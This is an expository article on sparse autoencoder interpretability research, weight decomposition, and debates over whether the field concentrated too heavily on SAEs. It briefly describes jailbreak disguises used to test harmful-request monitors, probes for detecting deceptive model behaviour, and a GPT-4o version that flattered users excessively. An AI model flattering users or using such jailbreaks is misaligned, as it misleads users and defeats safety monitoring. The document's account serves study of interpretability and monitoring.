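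An SAE's sparsity penalty doesn't always favour combinations. If three colours and three shapes were active at once, there would be nine active pairs but only six separate concepts, so the penalty would favour the separate concepts. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that the model doesn't necessarily use the sparser description.

Another of their examples is a layer that uses ten neurons to approximate x². The ten activations form a ten-dimensional space, but the next layer uses only one direction in it, the one that adds up to x². The other nine dimensions are by-products of the calculation. Someone who sees only the activations has no reason to pick out the direction the next layer uses.

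In a network this small, the direction is easy to find from the next layer's weights. Finding it would be much harder in a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions in superposition. The leftover directions might even look interpretable, because they would tend to be active on related inputs.

Activations can also contain patterns from the data that the model doesn't use. If every input pair (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, the activations will reflect the curve even if the model processes x and y independently.

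Anthropic pointed out in April 2024 that ordinary dictionary learning is limited because it ignores gradients and weights. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* went further, arguing that the features a model uses in its computation don't have to form a dictionary for its activations.

Several commenters thought the argument was good but the title too strong. One noted that researchers can change a feature and see whether the model's output changes as expected, which helps separate patterns the model uses from patterns in the data. Another argued that it would already be amazing to know that a model represents red and square, even if an SAE bundled them together. A third wanted fully reverse-engineered toy models to check these worries on, layer by layer.

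One author replied that a model's neurons also contain all the information in its activations, with no reconstruction error, and that a decomposition's whole job is to work out which combinations the model uses. In reply to the commenter who wanted toy models, an author agreed that the argument was not a "knockdown" one. That seems right, because the examples show how SAEs could mislead but not how often they do so in real models. The argument is also weaker against transcoders and crosscoders, which use information from more than one place in the network, although the authors thought the standard versions had similar problems.

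### Decomposing weights instead

Weight decomposition writes all of a network's weights, θ, as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

There are infinitely many ways to split a network's weights into components that add up to the original. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) looked for a split where each component is as simple as possible and the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.

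For example, a small layer might have the weight matrix W = [2 0; 0 5], where the semicolon separates the rows. W is the sum of A = [2 0; 0 0] and B = [0 0; 0 5]. On the input (3, 0), the layer outputs (6, 0) whether B is present, halved or missing, so only A affects the output for that input. The aim is to find components like A and B in a network where nobody knows them in advance.

Braun and colleagues' method estimates how much each component influenced the output, keeps only the most influential, and trains those to reproduce the original output. It found the known mechanisms in three toy networks, including one that spread its computations across layers. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) soon proposed another weight-based method, on the grounds that activations show which features a model has extracted but reveal little about how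 it derived them.

The first method needed too many computing resources for real models, because every component was as large as the whole network. It also worked only within a narrow range of settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the components much smaller by splitting each weight matrix into pieces of the form uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million entries, but each piece can be stored as 3,840 numbers.

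Their method also tests importance by intervention, which brings it closer to causal approaches. A second network predicts each piece's importance g for a given input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A piece with g = 1 stays as it is, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. A further penalty keeps the values of g low, so the method has to find pieces that can usually be removed with little effect on the output.

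The network's output must stay roughly the same when any combination of unimportant pieces is removed. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does, so both count as important. Without this rule, a method could create a separate piece for every training example and reproduce the outputs perfectly without showing anything about how the network works.

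By June 2025, Sharkey thought SAE research was in crisis. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) described this research as the field's second wave and suggested that weight decomposition might contribute to a third, but stressed that the method had not yet been shown to solve the second wave's problems in practice. One of its theoretical attractions is that weight components have to add up to the original network, whereas an SAE can have any number of latents. This constraint should make it harder to keep splitting one concept into many.

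The method has since moved beyond toy networks:

| Published | Work | Largest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | Braun and colleagues | Toy networks |
| June 2025 | Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey | Slightly larger toy networks |
| April 2026 | Bushnaq and colleagues, at Goodfire and MATS | A language model with 67 million parameters |
| September 2026 | Cao and colleagues, at the University of Florida | Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters |

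*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version with an adversary, which searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage. The method decomposed a four-layer model into 9,972 working pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. Many of the pieces were interpretable, and some in the attention layers did one job across several attention heads, which other methods had struggled to capture.

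Accuracy is still a problem. With only the important pieces left, the small model predicted text about as well as it had after 8% to 12% of its training. The figure was 27% when the researchers shrank the unimportant pieces by random amounts instead of removing them. At the same sparsity, the method gave better reconstructions than transcoders when each was trained with its usual objective. It had no clear lead when the objectives were matched, but it performed better than transcoders when the test differed from the training.

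The adversary could also still seriously damage the model's predictions. On a scale where zero means identical, they differed from the original's by 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and by 40.2 after 320. Some sets of pieces that the method scores as unimportant are therefore vital in combination.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one piece by hand so that the model completed emoticons with the letter "o". A conventional add-on to the weights, trained on 947 examples, made the same change with fewer side effects than the hand edit. The researchers acknowledged that they had picked a favourable case. They suggested that future work could express each training update as a change to particular pieces, which would connect the method to developmental interpretability.

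*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies weight decomposition to a model more than 100 times larger. To do this, it reintroduces activations, decomposing them together with the weights and tying each weight component to the activation features it reads or writes.

### Did SAEs hold back weight decomposition?

Work on SAEs plausibly delayed weight decomposition. In April 2024 Sharkey planned to spend at least two years on an agenda that began with better SAEs, and weight decomposition depended on a few people at Apollo. If they had started on it that spring, they might have had results some months earlier.

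But weights were also unpopular for reasons unrelated to SAEs. A layer with 768 inputs can have millions of weights, and Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that this was a good reason to study activations first. Sharkey's account also suggests that working on SAEs helped him see what a better method would need, so the team might not have turned to weights without that experience.

Weight decomposition also benefited from the SAE boom. Braun and colleagues used BatchTopK, an SAE technique from Nanda's MATS stream. Bart Bussmann, who had led the work on BatchTopK, later co-wrote the 2026 paper. Most of that paper's core contributors worked at Goodfire, whose first published research was on SAEs, and another author had a grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The focus on SAEs could plausibly have delayed weight decomposition by some months, but by 2026 weight decomposition may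 well have had more people and money than it would have had without SAEs.

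## Who said the field was too concentrated, and what was the answer?

The clearest complaint in 2024 that too many researchers had settled on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came from Christopher Potts of Stanford University on 5 August. Most critics that year instead thought that people overrated the results, wanted comparisons with simpler methods, or thought that the field ignored earlier research on language models. Defenders answered these points in detail, but few defended the concentration on SAEs. By March 2025, Google DeepMind's own SAE researchers had come to hold a view close to Potts's.

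### Were the results overrated?

This argument began before the SAE boom. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), Neel Nanda debated the question with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Much of the debate was about how complete an explanation of a model has to be.

The sceptics wanted explanations to account for about 99% of a large model's performance. They put GPT-3.5 at roughly 98 on a scale where a model that knows little more than word frequencies scores 0 and GPT-4 scores 100. An explanation that covered 90% of GPT-4's performance could therefore miss everything that made it more capable than GPT-3.5, and the new dangers might be in that part.

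Nanda found this compelling but doubted that the standard had to be so high. He thought the two models differed mostly in a few crucial places, which a partial explanation might still capture. His best example of an explained component was an attention head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses copying. That description accounted for 77% of the head's effect, while a more specific one accounted for only 30% to 40%.

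Nanda also suggested that really good SAEs might clear up much of the remaining mess, though he would have been "pretty surprised" if they reached the precision the sceptics wanted. One sceptic replied that this was coherent but a different argument, because it relied on a future solution to superposition, whereas Nanda had started from the promise of existing results. The sceptic's description of the case for SAEs was fair at the end of 2023, when researchers had tried them only on small models.

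Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, renewed the criticism in May 2024. He had made ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do, and three came true when the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet appeared. He argued that Anthropic was offering demonstrations in place of competitive tests of whether SAEs beat other methods at something useful. He was criticizing one laboratory's work rather than how the field had divided its effort.

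Greenblatt said that people systematically overrated work of this kind. Others replied that only a large laboratory could test whether SAEs scaled to commercial models. That is a good defence of Anthropic's paper, but a weaker one of the many small SAE projects that followed, most of which had nothing to do with scaling.

Bushnaq made a more technical version of the complaint. He estimated that a model with one of the best SAEs inserted usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people outside interpretability didn't realise this, perhaps partly because of how nearly all SAE papers reported their losses. The sceptics in the 2023 debate had made much the same point, since a few percentage points on the usual scale can represent most of a model's training.

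### Comparisons with simpler methods

The best-known SAE demonstration was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer because Anthropic had amplified the bridge latent. In *Methodological disaster zone* (Potts, 2026), a set of notes to a comic rap about the dispute, Potts objects that Anthropic didn't compare this with the best rival interpretability methods or with prompting, which can also get a chatbot to talk about a bridge.

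Potts has a stake in this, because he helped develop distributed alignment search, a competing method, and AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at steering. No method that works on a model's internals beat prompting at the basic version of the steering task. The argument isn't over. Potts wrote the rap after another group published a reply to AxBench, claiming in its title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

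Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic had a general answer to demands for benchmarks, which was that interpretability was still working out its goals and researchers needed room to explore without fixed measures of success. Potts has some sympathy with this, because benchmarks can encourage people to make small improvements to old ideas. But he began his career in linguistics, where a running joke is that Noam Chomsky's "Minimalist Program" of 1995 is still only a program 30 years later.

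Potts also thinks a field without benchmarks is more likely to follow fashion. An unknown group with an odd idea can get attention by doing well on a shared test. Without such a test, popular groups get attention whatever they do, and everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. If that is right, the shortage of comparisons helped cause the concentration on SAEs. Potts's group built AxBench in a few months on a small budget, and he thinks Anthropic could afford to produce a new version every week.

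In June 2025, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* offered a more specific defence. It accepts that SAEs may be a poor way of acting on known concepts, such as detecting harmful requests, but recommends them for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for. On this view, the failures and successes are compatible because they come from different kinds of task. This claim is narrower than the one many people made in 2024, when steering a model with a known latent was one of the main attractions of SAEs.

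Potts doubts even the narrower claim. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, while the number of possible concepts may be infinite, and nobody has shown that training reliably finds the most important ones. If a concept is missing from the dictionary, researchers can't tell whether the model lacks it or the SAE missed it unless they change the settings and train again, which is expensive. Potts estimates that reproducing Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope would cost between $210,000 and $350,000 in computing power, and that the same money could train an enormous number of small supervised models.

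### Earlier research on language models

University researchers had a different complaint. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two communities that studied language models separately. Natural language processing (NLP) researchers had been examining what these models represent since about 2016. The mechanistic interpretability movement began with image models and turned to language in 2021, without engaging with the NLP researchers already studying it. Until mid-2023, its members shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, so many NLP researchers didn't know the movement was growing.

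By 2023, some researchers were publicly complaining that earlier NLP research was being overlooked. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, praised a paper on controlling language models through their representations but regretted that it ignored about five years of relevant research. The researchers he named included Dan Hendrycks, who later became a prominent critic of mechanistic interpretability, so evidently people who didn't work on circuits or SAEs overlooked NLP research too.

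SAEs also had precedents in NLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the "flurry of followup work" on SAEs to Anthropic's promising results, and note that sparse codes were a longstanding interest in NLP. Potts points to SPINE, a 2017 method that trained sparse autoencoders on word vectors, and to earlier versions, including one in course notes from 2011.

Ignoring this history could cause practical problems as well as annoy people. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that many badly designed probing experiments seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. SAE researchers faced a similar finding early in 2025. According to Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a paper by Heap and others found that SAEs with automatically written descriptions seemed to work just as well on networks with random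 weights as on trained ones.

However, a commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that Anthropic had already run the same check on a random network in 2023. Many of the latents each responded to a single token, and Anthropic could make little sense of the rest. Single-token latents are the easiest kind for a language model to describe, so they can score well without revealing anything about what a network has learned. The commenter concluded that the scoring method was at fault and that SAEs on trained networks were still much better, though he considered the new paper a valid contribution.

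In Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, the two groups overlooked each other more than either excluded the other. At a 2023 panel, Nanda conceded that his community's growing engagement with academic conferences had not extended to specialist NLP venues. A conference policy on preprints had discouraged participation there, and the organisers have since changed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular, and observe that NLP researchers began to call their own work "mechanistic" partly because students and funders liked the word. The complaint is valid but isn't really about SAEs, since the movement could have neglected the same research if it had spent 2024 on circuits instead.

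### Too many people on one technique

Only a few critics complained about how the field divided its effort itself. Besides Potts, they included Daniel Tan, who had worked on SAEs in the training phase of Nanda's MATS stream. Tan raised the subject in *mech interp lacks good paradigms* (Tan, 2024) and again in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (Tan, 2024). The DeepMind team of Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) also raised it, as did Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*.

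| Date | Critic | Wording | What it was about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 July 2024 | Tan, reporting what some people felt | "over-subscribed" | Mechanistic interpretability |
| 5 August 2024 | Potts | "rapid convergence" | SAEs |
| 30 December 2024 | Tan | "bandwagon" | SAEs |
| March 2025 | Smith and colleagues | "somewhat over invested" | SAEs |
| 15 May 2025 | Hendrycks and Hiscott | "overinvesting" | Mechanistic interpretability |

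None of these critics seems to have used the word "monoculture", and the term doesn't appear to have been common in the dispute. Potts, who came closest to the idea, thought the evidence for SAEs called for "a diversified portfolio across the field".

In his original tweet, Potts wrote that the convergence on SAEs "seems premature to me", because they had no record of empirical successes that would justify focusing on them to the exclusion of other options. In 2026, he wrote that people had treated SAEs as the whole of interpretability from roughly 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025, and that he often met junior researchers who thought no other approach was conceivable.

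Potts also wrote that the field had gone "all-in" on SAEs. This overstates their share of its output, since about a fifth of the interpretability papers in the best available sample from autumn 2024 were on SAEs. His account is better evidence of what people talked about and what newcomers believed than of what researchers published. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* calls variations on the SAE the "predominant methodology" for extracting features from a model's representations. That claim is more limited, because it could be true even if most researchers weren't extracting features.

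The outsider who began the discussion in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* guessed that SAEs made up half of mechanistic interpretability, and found this reassuring because it seemed unlikely that so many talented people were mistaken. One reply was that maybe they were, though not for the reasons in the paper under discussion. The commenter who had defended SAEs against that paper was also "really glad" that Apollo Research had moved on to decomposing weights, and thought this work deserved about three times as many votes as it had received on the forum.

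### Why Daniel Tan left

Tan describes joining the boom and then leaving it. He became convinced that circuits made of SAE latents would let researchers understand language models from end to end, so he "committed fully to the nascent SAE bandwagon". He built a tool for viewing such circuits at a hackathon, then extended the method during Nanda's training phase. He saw some encouraging signs, but mainly concluded that existing SAEs might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about circuits. He also looked for the circuits behind refusal in a small Gemma model and found little of interest.

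Tan's reasons for leaving went well beyond SAEs. He wanted to know about a model's goals and beliefs, and mechanistic work seemed too far from those questions. He thought that researchers couldn't agree on what a feature was, and that the most interesting circuit found in a language model was still the recipient-finding circuit in GPT-2 Small. He also blamed his own motivation and a lack of good mentorship. He planned to study models mostly through experiments on their behaviour, starting with a MATS place under Owain Evans in January 2025.

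In a comment under the post, Tan described a mechanistic interpretability "bubble" in which people chose increasingly esoteric topics. He claimed that SAE work done outside big labs probably interested nobody beyond the field. If he was right, the researchers with the fewest resources were taking a large career risk on one technique.

One commenter replied that mechanistic work would be the best approach if there were plenty of time before very powerful AI arrived, but agreed that there probably wasn't. Logan Riggs Smith, an author of the September 2023 SAE paper, told Tan that more capable AI would make ambitious interpretability possible in time. Tan wasn't persuaded, but he acknowledged that he was leaving just as demonstrations that beat baselines were starting to appear and public optimism was high, so his pessimism wasn't typical at the end of 2024.

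### DeepMind's doubts and Sam Marks's reply

DeepMind's team was a more surprising critic, since both of its main goals in April 2024 had concerned SAEs. Smith and colleagues reasoned that the field's large investment had made most sense if SAEs were going to transform everything else researchers wanted to do, which now looked less likely. Linear probes had beaten SAEs in the team's own test on harmful requests, and other groups had reported failures in probing, steering and making models unlearn things. No single failure was decisive, but the team thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should have been easier to find tasks where they clearly beat baselines.

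Smith and colleagues presented over-investment in SAEs as speculation, and they did not estimate how many people worked on SAEs or how many should. They said SAEs were not useless and still wanted research on them, but with less effort spent on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on understanding what limited SAEs.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, questioned what the harmful-request test had shown. He thought it tested whether a classifier works better on unfamiliar examples when it can use only a few concepts. Even a perfect SAE might not help with that. More generally, he argued that when an ordinary method beats an SAE at a task, the main lesson is that the task didn't need interpretability. He counted a linear probe as an ordinary method if researchers use it only to classify and never study the direction it learned.

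Marks accepted that other evidence counted against SAEs in particular, such as poor reconstruction, vague latents or worse performance than another interpretability technique. Evidence against SAEs alone is a reason to move researchers to circuits or weight decomposition, whereas evidence against interpretability in general is a reason for them to leave the field.

Nanda answered that one experiment wasn't the only reason he had changed his mind. He was also influenced by the other failed applications, the flaws found in SAEs, and how contrived most of the successes seemed. He said people cared about detecting harmful intent, and he would have been content if SAEs had come a close second, but the large gap suggested to him that they had failed to find the right concepts. His colleague Arthur Conmy thought SAEs were still underperforming relative to the field's investment in them. Tom McGrath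 of Goodfire said his company was attached to the goal of learning something new from a model without labels, not to the details of SAEs.

The two sides had partly hoped for different things. Marks came to see that many people had expected SAEs to lead to a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents, and he agreed that those people probably needed to change their views a lot. He had wanted only a rough understanding that was good enough to use. In one project, his group used SAE latents to stop a classifier of biographies from relying on gender, without labelled data that isolated gender. Deleting certain words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still expected interpretability to help in harder cases where suitable data doesn't exist.

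### Hendrycks's case against the whole field

Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted less money and attention for all mechanistic interpretability. In their AI Frontiers article, they compared AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A model's weights can fill terabytes, and they doubted that anyone could summarise its behaviour in a paragraph without losing the rare cases in which risks often arise. They also wanted support for the field to depend on its track record instead of "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

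However, the track record they describe covers more than mechanistic interpretability. It includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from those methods. SAEs are only one item on the list, so the article isn't mainly about concentration within the field. It recommends Hendrycks's own approach, representation engineering, as the alternative.

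The person who started the discussion in *SAE vs. RepE* saw no reason to choose between the two and cited Anthropic's demonstrations as encouraging. A commenter agreed that SAEs deserved further investment but said it depended on the project. The commenter was less interested in applying SAEs to yet another model or problem without a baseline than in fixing a known flaw or comparing SAEs with strong alternatives. The same commenter found one of the demonstrations odd. To replace the concept of Texas with that of China, Anthropic had multiplied the Texas latents by −2, when setting them to zero should have been enough if they had cleanly captured the concept.

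Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answered the broader claim that neural networks are too complex for anyone to understand. He argued that people built these networks and can inspect every part of them, so the task should be easier than biology, and biologists haven't given up. But he conceded that interpretability had not yet come close to making AI safe. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, OpenAI found the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it through training and instructions, apparently without using circuits or latents. Potts also advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety".

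### Did the retreat go too far?

After DeepMind's announcement, some researchers began to worry that the field was turning away from SAEs too sharply. Garriga-Alonso kept meeting people who told him that SAEs didn't work and implied that he should do something else, and he called this "an overcorrection". He had little stake in the technique, since he had ignored it when it was most popular and it hadn't helped his own research on small recurrent networks.

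Garriga-Alonso thought that SAEs already find a good number of interpretable concepts, and that researchers can work around their errors. An SAE may capture only about 80% of the variation in a model's activations, but a researcher tracing a circuit can put everything it missed into one extra component. If that component matters for the behaviour under study, the SAE has left out something important. If not, the circuit may be sound despite the poor reconstruction. He also proposed improvements, such as letting an SAE use earlier tokens when it chooses latents. These are reasons for some people to continue working on SAEs, but he had no results yet showing that the improvements would work.

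Potts thought researchers had rushed into SAEs prematurely, but he also found their haste to abandon them irrational. In his view, they had given negative results little weight until influential insiders began to voice doubts, and then they abruptly changed their minds. He compared this to deciding that carpentry is useless after learning that jigsaws are good only for cutting curves.

Google DeepMind's team went further on 1 December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems with measurable progress. It called on more researchers in industry and academia who shared the team's goals to do the same. Potts thought four years was a short trial for a goal that might take 40 or even 400, though he accepted that smaller wins made more sense for people whose aim was safety. The new programme covers far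 more than one technique, but an influential laboratory was again recommending a direction to the rest of the field.

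## What did the concentrated effort produce?

Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produced useful free tools, a clearer idea of the technique's limits, and only a few cases in which an SAE beat a simpler method at a practical task. SAEs did best when researchers were exploring a model or a dataset without knowing what they would find. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved most of their effort elsewhere, though both still use tools that grew out of this work.

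### Better scores

Researchers spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active latents. New training methods improved this trade-off, but Google DeepMind later struggled to say how useful the improvement was. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful for a given purpose.

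One common score also made reconstructions look better than they were. It compares the damage from inserting an SAE with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Each L is a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.5 with the SAE and rises to 12 with the activations set to zero. The SAE then recovers 9.5/10, or 95%. Setting activations to zero damages the model so badly that almost any replacement would score well by comparison. Yet a rise of 0.5 multiplies the model's perplexity by about 1.65, which can cancel much of the improvement from training.

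Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's SAE paper, agreed with Bushnaq that this score gave "misleadingly big numbers". Gao preferred to express the damage as lost computing power and to measure separately how well people could explain when each latent activates. Neel Nanda replied that researchers didn't know how to evaluate SAEs.

Interpretability scores were also flawed, because researchers usually averaged them over all latents, however often each was active. Smith and colleagues describe how a useless SAE could score well this way. Suppose activations have 4,000 numbers and the SAE has 100,000 latents. If 96,000 latents each detect one particular pair of words, and the other 4,000 copy the activation, 96% of the latents are easy to describe. The remaining 4% do nearly all the reconstruction and explain nothing. Weighting each latent's score by how often it is active fixes this. With this weighting,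 the DeepMind team found that most kinds of SAE became less interpretable as more latents were active at once, a pattern that the ordinary average had hidden.

A plausible description is weak evidence, as the results on networks with random weights had already suggested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods with this problem, including probes as well as SAEs. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

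SAEBench, the test suite built by MATS alumni, was a useful response because it includes tests of what an SAE can do. One of these is based on an experiment in which Farrell and colleagues tried to make a model forget things. SAEBench showed that better scores on the standard metrics did not reliably make SAEs more useful. Some of the progress of 2024 was therefore only in those scores, though nobody has measured how much.

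Smith and colleagues saw a different kind of improvement in one new design, the Matryoshka SAE, which they thought had made real progress on absorption. Absorption happens when a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's examples. For instance, a latent for dogs might not activate on poodles because poodles have a separate latent.

Google DeepMind wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" and that, in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable. It thought it would have made much faster progress by testing SAEs on practical tasks.

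### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The team eventually ran such a test and published the results in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful requests, even disguised ones. A dense linear probe, which uses every number in the activation, might learn accidental patterns in its training examples. The researchers expected a probe that used only a few SAE latents to learn the main concepts instead, and so do better on unfamiliar prompts.

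Smith and colleagues trained their probes on 4,046 prompts and held back another 1,014 of the same kind to check them. They disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. One was an instruction to play a character in a television show. They also turned harmful text into harmless prompts, for example by asking only how many words it contained.

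A further 3,850 prompts came from a shifted distribution, with different source datasets and disguises from those in the training examples. One of the new harmless prompts was an instruction to repeat the text in capitals.

The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers evaluated them by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

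| Probe | Familiar prompts | Shifted prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Failed to fit even the training set | Worse than the dense probe, though the best came close in some cases |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 below the dense probe | 0.048 below the dense probe |

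The sparse probes matched the dense one on familiar prompts but did worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had predicted they would do better.

The last row suggests one reason. A linear probe on the reconstruction can use everything the SAE preserves, so its lower score points to information the SAE lost. The loss had little effect on familiar prompts, but it lowered the score to about 0.95 on shifted ones. There, the probe ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with roughly one in 1,000 for the dense probe.

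The team also considered whether its SAEs were unsuited to chat, since Gemma Scope's SAEs had been trained on ordinary text. It fine-tuned them on conversations and trained others on conversations from scratch. Both approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe.

### Was the test fair?

A reader of the post argued that the test put the SAE at a large disadvantage. An SAE's latents can't contain more information than the activations they come from, and a linear probe trained on clean examples should find nearly the best direction for whatever the labels mark. The model's concept of harm may also match the human one in most cases but not all. An SAE that found the model's concept would then score worse on this test, even though that concept is what interpretability researchers should want to find. The reader suggested predicting something about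 the model instead, such as whether it was about to refuse.

This is a good objection to using the result to judge whether SAEs find a model's real concepts. It is a weaker defense of using SAEs as monitors, because monitoring is meant to catch requests that people consider harmful.

In hindsight, Smith and colleagues were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, the SAE might have missed some of those concepts or learned them badly, or it might have learned accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. Only the first would be a basic problem with the method, since better training might fix the others.

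The design had two further weaknesses. The dense probe scored 0.999, so an SAE could at best have matched it. The researchers had also used SAE latents to find and remove accidental differences between their harmful and harmless prompts. The dense probe might otherwise have learned those differences and done worse on the shifted prompts, so its score may have depended partly on the SAE.

The result is still informative because other groups got similar ones. Apollo Research found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Anthropic researchers who studied misuse of biology found a slight advantage for SAEs, which came from taking each latent's highest value in the prompt before training the classifier. DeepMind's team tried the same method and gained little. The team suggested that the evidence of harmful intent in its task was concentrated near the end of the prompt,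 whereas evidence of biological misuse might be spread throughout.

### Probing, steering and unlearning

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025), a broader study of probing published at about the same time, compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on a wide range of datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, SAE probes rarely outperformed ordinary ones, and did so mainly when many of the training labels were wrong and possibly when there were few examples. They did better on simple properties for which the SAE had one highly relevant latent. Taking each latent's highest value across the prompt sometimes gave SAE probes an advantage over probes that read a single token, but not consistently over probes with an attention mechanism, which can also gather information from the whole prompt.

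*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on detecting concepts and steering a model's output. The researchers used chat versions of Gemma 2 in two sizes and studied two layers in each. They took 500 concepts for each layer from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents, so in principle the SAE had a latent for every concept. The competing methods learned each concept from 144 examples written by an AI model or taken from the model under study. The researchers reported a price of less than $0.00006 per written example, so the examples for one concept cost under a cent.

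For steering, another AI model gave each answer a score from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge fluently but ignores the question therefore gets an overall score of zero.

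Prompting came first and fine-tuning second. The only activation-based method competitive with them was one that Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, which learns a single direction for both detection and steering. SAEs did worse than this method on both tasks, and also worse than the difference in means, the basic kind of steering vector, computed by subtracting one average activation from another. The difference in means was among the best methods for detection. The detection test was fairly demanding and included, for example, text that used a word from the concept in an unrelated sense.

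One possible explanation is that the SAEs had suitable latents but poor labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this in *Steering LLMs?* by labelling latents with human data instead of descriptions from a language model. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, whose users add tags such as "baseball". A latent received a tag if its activity predicted which posts had that tag. They then discarded latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all latents.

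With these changes, SAEs came close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but they still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen think that prompting is a somewhat unfair comparison, because developers train chat models to follow instructions, though they accept that it matters for practical use. Their results are good evidence that bad labels and a shared steering strength had lowered SAEs' scores. But they chose the latents that matched best, and an SAE may not have a good latent for the concept a user wants to steer towards. Their approach also requires labelled data, whereas one of the main attractions of SAEs was that they didn't need labels.

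Smith and colleagues counted Farrell and colleagues' unlearning experiment as another negative result. Other methods also struggle with unlearning. Shone and Dunlap found in 2026 that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it. Failing at unlearning is therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than losing to a simple method that works.

### Where SAEs helped

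The DeepMind team's best result with SAEs came from checking its own data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers rechecked their datasets and found that only the harmless one contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. They doubted they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems more simply, by reading the texts that a linear probe scored highest, so SAEs seem convenient for this job but not essential.

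An SAE can also help check data intended for a different model. Someone training a large model that has no SAEs could run the data through Gemma 2 and look at its SAE latents, because any problem would be in the data itself.

Another success was the MATS project on latents that track whether a model recognises a person or film. The scholars found these latents while studying why models make things up. Raising or lowering them could make the model invent an answer instead of saying it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answer to an easy question. Google DeepMind found this persuasive because the scholars' search had made no reference to refusing to answer, so they had used an SAE to find something they weren't looking for.

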